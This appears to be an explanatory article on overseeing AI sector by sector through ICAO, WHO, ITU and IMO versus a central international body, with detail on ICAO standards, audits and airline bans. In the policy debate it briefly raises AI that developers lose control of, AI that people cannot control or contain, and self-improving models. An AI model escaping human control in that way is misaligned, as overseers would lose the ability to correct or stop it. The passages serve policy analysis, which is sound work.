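# Governing AI sector by sector through ICAO, WHO, ITU and other specialized agencies

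## What the specialized agencies are and why AI raises the question of who oversees it

Sectoral oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means overseeing AI through the bodies that already regulate the fields in which people use it. Internationally, most of these bodies are specialized agencies of the United Nations, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aircraft and the World Health Organization (WHO) for medicine. The rival proposal is a central body, a single international organization with authority over AI itself, whatever its use. Governments have not created one so far. Airlines, hospitals, shipowners and telephone companies already use AI, and any international rules that apply to them come mostly from organizations that governments founded for other purposes, the oldest in 1865.

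### What makes an organization a specialized agency

The term "specialized agency" comes from the UN Charter of 1945. *The Constitutional Background*, from CEB, the board of heads of UN organizations, reproduces Article 57 of the Charter. The article covers organizations that governments have established by agreement among themselves and that have wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health or related fields. Such an organization becomes a specialized agency by making an agreement with the UN under Article 63. The Economic and Social Council, the UN organ for these fields, negotiates the agreement, and the General Assembly approves it. Article 63 also lets the Council coordinate the agencies' work, but only through consultation and recommendations.

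UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a page of the UN's procurement portal, lists fifteen specialized agencies. Each has its own legislative and executive bodies, secretariat and budget. Two are much older than the UN. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) continues the International Telegraph Union of 1865, and the Universal Postal Union dates from 1874. The agencies' independence matters for AI because each agency's member states decide its mandate, meaning the subjects and powers that its treaty and governing bodies give it. If the UN Secretary-General thinks that WHO should do more about AI, or ICAO less, only the members of those agencies can make the change.

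The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical arms, often serve as models in debates about AI, but neither is a specialized agency. Both have their own treaties, members and budgets, and both have agreements with the UN. The UN Global Marketplace (UNGM) classes them as "related organizations" because those agreements do not refer to Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) makes the same point about the IAEA but uses "specialized agencies" for all the organizations for convenience, which helps explain why the label is often used loosely.

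Specialized agencies report to the Economic and Social Council, while the IAEA and OPCW, according to the notes on a UN system chart that UNCTAD hosts, report to the General Assembly and the Security Council. OPCW's agreement with the UN, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), recognizes it as an "independent, autonomous international organization" and provides for its Executive Council to bring cases of particular gravity and urgency directly to both bodies. The Security Council, unlike the Economic and Social Council, can impose sanctions.

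Unlike the specialized agencies, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) is part of the UN itself. The Economic and Social Council set it up in 1947 as one of what are now five regional commissions, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe*, and its major aim is pan-European economic integration. But governments well outside Europe also use it to agree on technical regulations for cars, so any account of who makes rules for self-driving cars should include it.

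The four specialized agencies that matter most for AI have purposes that fit in a line each:

- ICAO helps 193 countries cooperate in civil aviation, chiefly by developing common technical standards for flying safely across borders.
- WHO has as its objective "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health".
- ITU, as ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond* describes it, allocates radio spectrum and satellite orbits and develops the technical standards that let networks connect.
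- The International Maritime Organization (IMO), according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is responsible for measures to make international shipping safer and more secure and to prevent pollution from ships.

None of these purposes mentions AI, but they can still cover it. An agency responsible for flight safety can concern itself with anything that affects flight safety, including software, though its powers determine what it can do.

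### Four powers

How much an agency can do about AI in its field depends on its power to make rules, check compliance, act in an emergency, and reach private firms. These powers vary greatly from agency to agency.

**Making rules.** An international rule may bind every member, only those that accept it, or nobody. WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) provides for all three. Under Article 19, the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention takes effect only for the states that accept it. Article 20 requires each state to act on the question within eighteen months and to give reasons if it has not accepted. Under Articles 21 and 22, the Assembly can also adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations within a set period.

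WHO can adopt such regulations on only five subjects: the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, standards for diagnostic procedures, the safety and purity of pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those products. It is not obvious where diagnostic software fits in this list, which dates from 1946. For subjects outside the list, the Assembly has to choose between a convention, which states may take years to accept, and a recommendation under Article 23, which can deal with any matter within WHO's competence but is not binding.

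ITU has a similar split between binding and voluntary rules. Article 4 of its constitution makes the Administrative Regulations, which govern the use of telecommunications, binding on all member states. Its technical standards, called ITU Recommendations, are voluntary unless a state writes them into law. ICAO manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs). States must apply the Standards among them or notify ICAO of how their own rules differ. ICAO typically needs about two years to take a new SARP from proposal to adoption.

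**Checking compliance.** A state can accept a rule and then fail to apply it because it is unwilling or lacks inspectors. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* reports that casualty rates and detentions of ships differ sharply between countries with a well-staffed maritime administration and countries without one, though all of them may have accepted the same conventions. IMO first met in 1959 but gained its first powers to check what governments were doing only in 1997, when amendments to the convention on the training of seafarers came into force. According to IMO's own history, audits of member states became mandatory under several of its main treaties on 1 January 2016.

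An IMO audit examines how well a government administers the rules, not its ships. Under many IMO conventions, other governments can inspect those ships in their ports and detain them until the owner has made repairs. IMO says that states first intended these inspections as a back-up to the work of the country where the ship is registered, and that they have proved extremely effective. They work because a ship has to come into port. A country whose hospitals or companies use an AI model over the internet has no equivalent opportunity to inspect the model.

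WHO's governing assembly meets once a year and its Executive Board at least twice, which is slow for an emergency. Article 28(i) of the WHO constitution therefore lets the Board take emergency measures "to deal with events requiring immediate action", such as authorizing the Director-General to take the necessary steps against an epidemic or to start urgent research. The wording is broad enough to cover a medical AI system that fails in many countries at once. But the Board must stay within WHO's functions and financial resources, and those functions are largely advising, coordinating and assisting. They do not include ordering a manufacturer to withdraw a product, and WHO can give a country emergency aid only if its government requests or accepts it. WHO could therefore warn countries quickly about a failing AI system, but national authorities would have to order it switched off.

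**Reaching private firms.** Companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models, so much of the argument depends on whether an agency can affect a company's conduct. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that founded ICAO, shows how far an agency can go. If two states disagree over how the Convention applies and negotiation fails, Article 84 allows either state to take the matter to the ICAO Council, a body of 36 states, which decides it. The losing side has sixty days to notify an appeal to an arbitral tribunal or an international court, whose ruling is final. If the Council then finds that an airline is not conforming to the final decision, Article 87 obliges every contracting state to keep that airline out of the airspace above its territory.

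That could be ruinous for an international airline. But ICAO itself never acts on the company in this procedure. A state has to bring the case, and states have to close their airspace. If a state defaults on its duties under this chapter, Article 88 provides for the Assembly to suspend that state's vote, which penalizes the state but not the airline.

Most agencies, including ICAO, address states, which must then regulate firms. ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities" and directs questions about a country's aviation rules to that country's civil aviation authority. A government that accepts an IMO convention likewise agrees to put it into national law and enforce it. An international rule about AI in the cockpit would thus depend on at least two bodies, ICAO and a national regulator, and weakness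 in either would limit its effect on airlines.

ITU is unusual in admitting companies as members. Its members include 194 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organizations. Its constitution entitles those that are Sector Members to take full part in the work of their sector. Membership gives ITU influence with industry and lets companies help write the standards, but it gives ITU no authority over those companies, which may help draft a Recommendation and then decline to follow it.

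### A technology without a sector of its own

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and leads its users to invent further things around it. Electricity is the standard example, and its regulation is the best precedent for sectoral oversight. Governments wrote the rules for electricity largely use by use. Building inspectors apply wiring codes, medical regulators test the insulation of devices that touch patients, and railway authorities set clearances for overhead lines. The International Electrotechnical Commission has set standards for electrical equipment since the early twentieth century, but they are voluntary and the Commission licenses nothing. No world authority licenses all uses of electricity, and hardly anyone argues that one should.

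Nuclear fission is an exception to this precedent. Governments created a separate international organization for it, the IAEA, because the materials and know-how used to generate electricity from fission could also be used to make bombs. Safety rules for wiring and appliances could not have reduced that danger, because it came from the power source itself. Supporters of sectoral oversight and supporters of a central body disagree in large part about whether AI is more like electricity in general or nuclear power in particular.

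Who oversees AI depends partly on the kind of AI. Some AI is a component that a company builds for one product, such as software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A regulator can test it against its stated purpose, much as it would test any other part of a medical device. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and go into many products. The same model can draft a hospital's discharge letters, summarize an aircraft maintenance manual and write code for a telephone network, and no regulator can list all its uses in advance. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time.

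Responsibility also divides differently for single-purpose components and general-purpose models. The developer trains a model, and the deployer puts it to use, for example in a hospital or an airline. The developer of a single-purpose component usually works in the sector, knows its rules and expects to meet its regulator. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no dealings with aviation or health authorities, and may not know that an airline or a clinic uses its model. The sector's regulator licenses the deployer and can question it, but the deployer did not choose the training data, usually cannot inspect the model's workings, and may learn of a change only after the developer has made it.

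By late 2026 these models are very capable and very common. METR, a research group that tests them, measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It has found that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles in less than a year. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such models, every week. The agencies now use AI themselves. At its 2026 Council session, ITU (2026) reported growing use of a machine translation tool trained on its own documents, as well as trials of AI interpretation. Delegates mostly felt that such tools should complement human staff rather than replace them.

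An aviation authority can examine what a model does in a cockpit, and a health regulator can examine what it does in a clinic. Each might approve its own use on good grounds while the same model serves thousands of other uses and has abilities that neither had reason to test. This raises the question of whether regulating each use is enough to regulate the technology.

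## The argument for dividing AI oversight by sector and the argument for one central body

The case for leaving AI to the sectors combines four claims, which different writers tend to defend separately:

1. AI does harm when somebody uses it for a purpose, so the place to control it is the point of use.
2. How much risk is acceptable depends on the setting. An error rate that nobody minds in a translation tool could be intolerable in a cockpit.
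3. Regulators in the sectors already have the expertise and the legal authority to judge these risks.
4. Governments need years to create a new treaty body, and AI changes faster than that.

If all four claims are true, governments should work through ICAO, WHO and the other agencies instead of waiting for a central body. The claims are most plausible for AI that a company has built for a known purpose. They are harder to defend for a frontier model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it.

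### Testing the four premises

Two Princeton computer scientists have made the best-known defense of the claim that harm arises in use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. The AI collects personal details from social media, chooses targets and writes persuasive emails. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. The main defenses therefore have to be downstream, in email filters, browsers and staff training. *AI safety is not a model property*, an earlier post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, separates this problem from jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers may learn to stop jailbreaks, but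 they cannot give a model knowledge of what its user will do next.

This argument is convincing for tasks that most people request innocently. It is less convincing for the few tasks with hardly any innocent use, and it wrongly assumes that the danger begins with a user, when a model can be dangerous before deployment. Thieves could copy a model from its developer. The developer could publish it for anyone to download, or lose control of it during testing or research. Such cases may involve no airline or hospital, and so give no sector regulator a reason to step in.

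The claim about context is sound for ordinary uses. Narayanan and Kapoor note that tasks within insurance range from deciding claims automatically to reading scanned text, and that risks may vary more within a field than between fields. An insurance or aviation regulator is better placed than a world body to tell such tasks apart. But if a model could help someone build a weapon that kills millions, it matters much less whether a shipping company or a hospital is using it. Context still affects who should have access, since people defending against an attack may need the same model.

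Most of the evidence that the sectors have the necessary expertise and authority is national. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk fields have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards, and they can penalize companies that fall short. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its license and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. International agencies have no comparable license to revoke. Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as a counterexample. It had no comparable tradition of safety regulation, its harms were hard to trace to a product, and regulators acted late.

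General-purpose models weaken this premise further. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should generally target a system's functions and effects, regardless of its technology. That works when a developer builds for a particular use, but less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not decide how others deploy it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, which favors distributed governance, accepts that an advanced model's full range of abilities is hard to establish even after extensive testing. Sector regulators test only for their own fields and license only deployers, so the premise about existing authority also fails for a model that is dangerous before deployment.

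Governments create treaty bodies slowly, and often only after a disaster. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war, and that the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His example of swift action is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. But this slowness is a reason to rely on existing agencies only where they have some authority to act. If none of them has authority over the developer of a dangerous model, slow treaty-making only prolongs the time the model goes without international oversight.

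### What earlier international regimes suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources.

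Cihon and colleagues are not persuaded by some critics' objection that AI is too varied for one organization to govern, since many governments have ministries for energy and the environment, which are also hard to define. A central body could also limit itself to high-risk applications or to the computing hardware that AI needs. Cihon and colleagues then weigh six considerations, of which two favor centralization, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design the body.

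One argument for a central body is political power. The WTO became so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. No environmental body has such authority over the others. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction. However, Cihon and colleagues concede that institutions like the WTO had the backing of the United States and may simply have reflected American power. In December 2019, two months before they presented their paper, the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. A central body for AI would be similarly vulnerable to obstruction by the United States and China.

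The other argument for one central body is efficiency. Environmental lawyers use the term "treaty congestion" for the burden on governments that must travel to many meetings, report to many secretariats and pay for overlapping work. Poorer states and civil society groups find it hardest to keep up. The same problem applies to AI, because every agency that takes up AI needs machine learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive, and a small country's delegation cannot follow AI at ICAO, WHO, ITU and IMO at once.

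Cihon and colleagues argue that central regimes are slow to build and brittle afterwards, which counts against centralization. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The two trade rounds are not fully comparable, because the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. The comparison is better evidence that large negotiations are slow than that centralized ones are. The specialized agencies have the same difficulty because their membership is also very wide.

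Cihon and colleagues' examples of brittleness also raise doubts about sectoral oversight, because both are specialized agencies. Critics accused WHO of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules. Cihon and colleagues add that the failure of a single body would affect many issues, whereas a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Dividing oversight gives this protection when the agencies have different weaknesses, but not when they all lack the same thing, such as authority over companies that train models.

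Negotiators also have to choose between wide membership and strict obligations. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has few legal obligations, partly so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. The states that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist strict rules. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and talks moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. This trade-off is perhaps the best supported of the six considerations, because there is already an example of it in AI.

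That move to the OECD also illustrates forum shopping, in which a government or company takes a matter to whichever body is most likely to give it the result it wants. Cihon and colleagues also count creating a new body and playing several off against each other as forum shopping. Rich countries moved intellectual property issues from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners and sympathetic governments used the same tactic to good effect when landmine talks stalled in the UN forum on conventional weapons. They left the forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines.

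In July 2025 China offered governments another forum when it announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and open to members regardless of their political values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, read this as "competitive regime creation", which means founding new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. They scored the organization one out of five for formal structure because it had no settled budget or voting rules. Forum shopping is harder within a sector, since an airline cannot choose IMO's rules over ICAO's, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not clearly fall under either agency.

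A central body can coordinate policy, or separate bodies can coordinate among themselves. The world's main tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually came together under the WTO, but that took decades and involved much forum shopping and inaction. AI policy may need to be coordinated sooner. Cihon and colleagues also note that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so such rules are hard to handle one sector at a time.

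The historical evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Each consideration rests on a few cases chosen to illustrate it, and in nearly all of them governments controlled the activity they were negotiating about. By contrast, Chesterman stresses that a few companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, likewise complained that people who propose institutional models from other fields have seldom examined in detail whether those models fit AI. States struggle to agree on central regimes for new technologies when a few states have far more at stake than others, or when industry knows much more than governments, and this finding does fit AI closely.

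Cihon and colleagues concluded that the effect of centralizing depends on the central body's design. A well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They thought fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, and proposed watching whether the various bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. A longer version of the paper, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to AI that could outperform people at every task.

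Their forecast has held up. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than a hundred AI governance institutions that found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* calls 2025 the year in which the debate turned from global coherence to fragmented regulation. The record on filling gaps is worse. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues listed AI-enabled cyber warfare and machine intelligence above the human level among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. The regime complex has grown a great deal since then, but in October 2026 Chesterman still found no international red lines for AI that people cannot control or contain.

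### Strengthening the bodies that exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, accept that this patchwork is inadequate but would rather repair it than replace it. They call it a weak regime complex, meaning that its members have some links but mostly work separately. The industrial standards bodies ISO and IEC, the engineers' society IEEE, and ITU all work on AI standards, so companies can choose whichever body suits them. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By early 2024, fewer than a quarter of the governments that backed it had worked with UNESCO on its tools for putting it into practice, and those that did nothing faced no consequences.

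They divide the obstacles to anything stronger into two kinds. First-order problems come from rivalry between states, as when the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and Chinese diplomats say this undermines cooperation. Second-order problems come from the institutions, which have more members, harder subjects and more overlap in their mandates than their founders planned for.

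Roberts and colleagues doubt the case for an "IAEA for AI" for several reasons. A fixed mandate would quickly become outdated. Governments disagree about what counts as harm from AI, and Roberts and colleagues argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. The organization would need unprecedented access to the inner workings of private companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. The IAEA itself opened in 1957 but gained real powers only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone's survival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that other writers share this worry and contrast the response to Hiroshima with the lack of agreement about AI. Roberts and colleagues consider a few narrower new bodies more realistic, but fear that these would add to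 the clutter of existing institutions.

They propose instead that existing bodies share information, agree on who does what and align their work around common expert advice. The OECD could supply the advice for now, perhaps on assignment from the G20, which includes China. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong treaty, the emphasis shifted to separate efforts by governments, cities and companies, with a UN scientific panel providing a common body of evidence.

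Chesterman reads the climate change precedent the opposite way, as a warning, because governments have been slow to act despite fairly clear scientific agreement. The claim about bottlenecks is also disputable, since Cihon and colleagues describe the supply of computing power as highly concentrated. More importantly, Roberts and colleagues show that a central body would be difficult to create and run, but they do not show that better coordination would give ICAO, WHO or the OECD any power over a frontier developer. Even if agencies share information well, they can still all lack the power to stop a release.

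### Control at the point of use or the point of development

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that stopping releases is the wrong aim. In their view, AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects depend on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. They support several regulators rather than one and prioritize resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If enforcement succeeded, many products would depend on a few models and share their flaws.

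They also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and for accidents with civilian AI they prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race because the country that runs an unsafe reactor suffers most of the harm. This is a good argument for national regulation, but only up to a point, because fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and a model that anyone can reach over the internet is even less tied to one country than a reactor is.

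The most direct opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will invalidate any calculation about what AI cannot do. Control at the point of use depends on people still being able to test, limit and withdraw a system after it reaches them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they argue that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A developer that uses a new model for its own research may skip those stages, and no aviation or health authority would be there to require them.

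Others want to control AI development to prevent misuse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and building safeguards into models so that they don't help attackers. Toner replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a serious version of this regime would be ineffective and damage freedom, and recommends resilience instead.

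In a later essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They also accept that restricting the most advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction can gain only a few months. They would devote that time to hospitals, schools, power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this requires many institutions to coordinate well, which the US government has not been good at.

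By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they call for major reform of institutions. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models or limiting their spread.

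The two sides therefore agree on more than their labels suggest, but they disagree about whether defenders can make good enough use of a delay of a few months, and whether a model could cause a catastrophe before it leaves its developer. If defenders can keep up, the specialized agencies have a large role even without reaching developers, because they can help hospitals, ports and networks withstand attacks, whichever model the attacker used. But strong defenses in each sector may come too late if a model can cause a catastrophe while it is still inside the company that trained it.

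### Sector bodies for uses, something else for frontier models

A hybrid arrangement would leave the uses of AI to sectoral agencies and give frontier models to a separate institution or agreement. This follows fairly naturally from where the sectoral argument fails, which is mostly on models that are dangerous before deployment. Chesterman similarly thinks governments can deal with bias and ordinary safety by applying existing human rights and product liability law, but that uncontrollable AI calls for new red lines. He would add minimal transparency rules so that an AI system's actions can always be traced to a person, company or state.

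Dividing oversight by sector may also suit international politics. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) draws on the distinction between high politics, which touches core national interests, and low politics, such as trade and energy, where cooperation can continue while security relations deteriorate. The United States and China could then keep agreeing about aircraft software or medical devices while they compete over frontier models. If one organization handled both subjects, the dispute over frontier models could block the easier work.

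A body for frontier models alone would still be hard to create, but it would need fewer parties. Roberts and colleagues observe that agreement among the United States, China and the European Union might be enough to deal with key risks, which would ease the conflict between breadth and depth. However, such a body would have less legitimacy. According to a UN estimate that Chesterman cites, only seven countries took part in all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives in 2024, while about a hundred took part in none.

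The line between the two tiers would also move. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* warns that thresholds based on a model's size or training compute soon lose relevance and can catch systems regulators never meant to include. Such thresholds can also miss dangerous systems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that a system's abilities can also come from outside the model, for instance when someone combines it with sensitive biological data. A model that passed every test at its developer could become dangerous in a laboratory, where the frontier body would no longer be monitoring it and a health regulator might not know what to look for.

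For that reason the two tiers could not work separately. A health regulator would need the frontier body's test results, and would need to know which model a hospital's software uses and when the developer changes it. The frontier body would depend on hospitals and airlines to report failures that no test had predicted.

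## How ICAO makes aviation standards and checks that states apply them

Sectoral oversight should work best in aviation, because ICAO has been writing safety rules since the 1940s and airlines have strong reasons to follow them. People who want international rules for AI often propose copying ICAO. But national authorities apply ICAO's rules, and other governments impose the most effective penalties for neglecting them.

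### From proposal to application

Article 37 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, requires ICAO to adopt standards on airworthiness, air traffic control, crew licences and other matters that concern "the safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". ICAO can therefore make rules about technologies developed after 1944 without a new treaty, as long as they affect flying. Its standards now fill 19 Annexes to the Convention.

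A 2024 amendment on air traffic management followed ICAO's usual process. It came from a panel of specialists, who draft the technical text. A panel's draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which manages ICAO's technical work. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but ICAO says they act independently and do not represent any state or region. After the Commission reviews the draft, ICAO asks all member states for comments, usually allowing about three months. The Commission then settles the text it recommends to the Council. According to ICAO, the process from proposal to adoption normally takes about two years.

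Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council must vote for a new Annex. The Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in November 2026 (Gibertini, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*, 2026), which raised the threshold from 24 votes to 27. In practice, ICAO sets its standards by consensus, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

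The Council adopted the air traffic amendment on 18 March 2024. In its letter to member states, ICAO (2024) gave 22 July as the effective date, on which the amendment would become final unless a majority of states had registered disapproval. States had to apply it from 28 November, the applicability date, about eight months after adoption. In a second letter, ICAO (2024) gave the same effective date for an amendment to Annex 11, on air traffic services, which the Council had adopted at the same meeting.

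The majority veto is very hard to use. With 193 members, 97 governments would have to object within a few months, and a government that does nothing counts as accepting the text.

Changing the Chicago Convention takes much longer than changing an Annex. The Assembly approved the enlargement of the Council in 2016, but Article 94 requires at least two thirds of member states to ratify such an amendment, and the new members took their seats ten years later. ICAO could put a standard for cockpit software that uses AI into an Annex, but it would probably need an amendment to the Convention to gain the power to inspect AI developers.

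Some technical standards also take years to introduce. In 2025, ICAO consulted states on making air traffic flow management, which keeps busy airspace from overloading, a mandatory service, with a target date of November 2030 for applying the change (*Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly*, 2025). States and companies may miss that date. A working paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly discusses recent difficulties in meeting applicability dates and suggests that drafters may have misjudged how complicated some standards would be to implement.

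### What a standard requires of a state

Article 38 lets a government notify ICAO of a difference instead of applying a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The government does not need ICAO to approve its reasons. For an amendment to a standard, it has sixty days from adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. The Council must then tell every other state about any difference.

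The Convention discourages states from using this apparently large loophole. Article 33 requires states to recognize each other's aircraft certificates and crew licences, provided that the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without that rule, an airline that flies to forty countries might have to satisfy forty regulators about every aircraft and pilot. A state whose requirements fall below the minimum loses the right to insist on recognition.

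Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and people. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its country certified it, the certificate must list the shortfalls, and the aircraft may fly abroad only with the permission of each country it enters. The same rules apply to a pilot whose licence does not meet the international standard. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air directly and allows no national differences.

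### Auditing governments

Other states can rely on a certificate only if the government that issued it supervises its airlines properly. ICAO checks this through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which audits governments and does not certify airlines or aircraft. The auditors look at whether a country's laws give its aviation authority enough power, whether the authority has qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors license and monitor airlines as they should.

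In 2025, ICAO carried out 15 of these audits and six validation missions, which check whether a state has corrected earlier failings. It identified one new Significant Safety Concern, its term for a deficiency that poses an immediate risk to safety. Under a parallel programme on aviation security, ICAO carried out 28 audits and two validation missions. It identified eight new concerns of similar urgency, and states resolved three.

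At 15 audits a year, ICAO would need almost thirteen years to visit all its members. It now monitors states continuously and chooses where to send its auditors, instead of visiting every state in a fixed rotation. With 676 staff for all its work, it has little alternative. Between audits, it therefore depends heavily on what each government reports about itself.

### Pressure from the large markets

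If a country does badly in an audit, other states can keep its airlines out, but ICAO cannot ground them. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, a scheduled international air service needs a country's permission to enter its territory. Article 16 also lets a country's authorities search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs and inspect its documents.

The United States and the European Union use these rights systematically. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign aviation authority meets ICAO's standards. If the authority does not, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. The country's airlines can then keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Because a downgrade restricts even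 well-run airlines, they have a reason to press their government to hire better inspectors.

The EU can ban airlines outright. In June 2026, 154 were banned, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports that in that update, the 48th since 2006, the Commission removed every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan from its list because the country had improved its oversight. The Commission added Air Express Algeria after EU experts found serious safety shortcomings. In a survey released at the same time, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline, so a listed airline may also lose European customers on routes outside Europe.

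Both programmes depend on ICAO's standards, since without them each ban would look like one country imposing its preferences on another. But US and EU authorities make the judgements themselves, and most of the pressure falls on smaller countries. A ban also matters less to an airline that never intended to fly to Europe or the United States. In the Commission's survey, 75% of respondents trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, but the respondents were Europeans, not people from the countries whose airlines were on it. Kyrgyzstan took about twenty years to improve, so exclusion is not a quick way to produce a competent regulator.

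### Interference with satellite navigation

Losing access to foreign airports is a serious threat to a state that wants its airlines to fly abroad, but a much weaker one to a state that endangers aircraft for what it sees as military reasons. ICAO's attempts to stop interference with satellite navigation from Russia and North Korea showed this. Such interference includes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals that aircraft use to find their position, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones.

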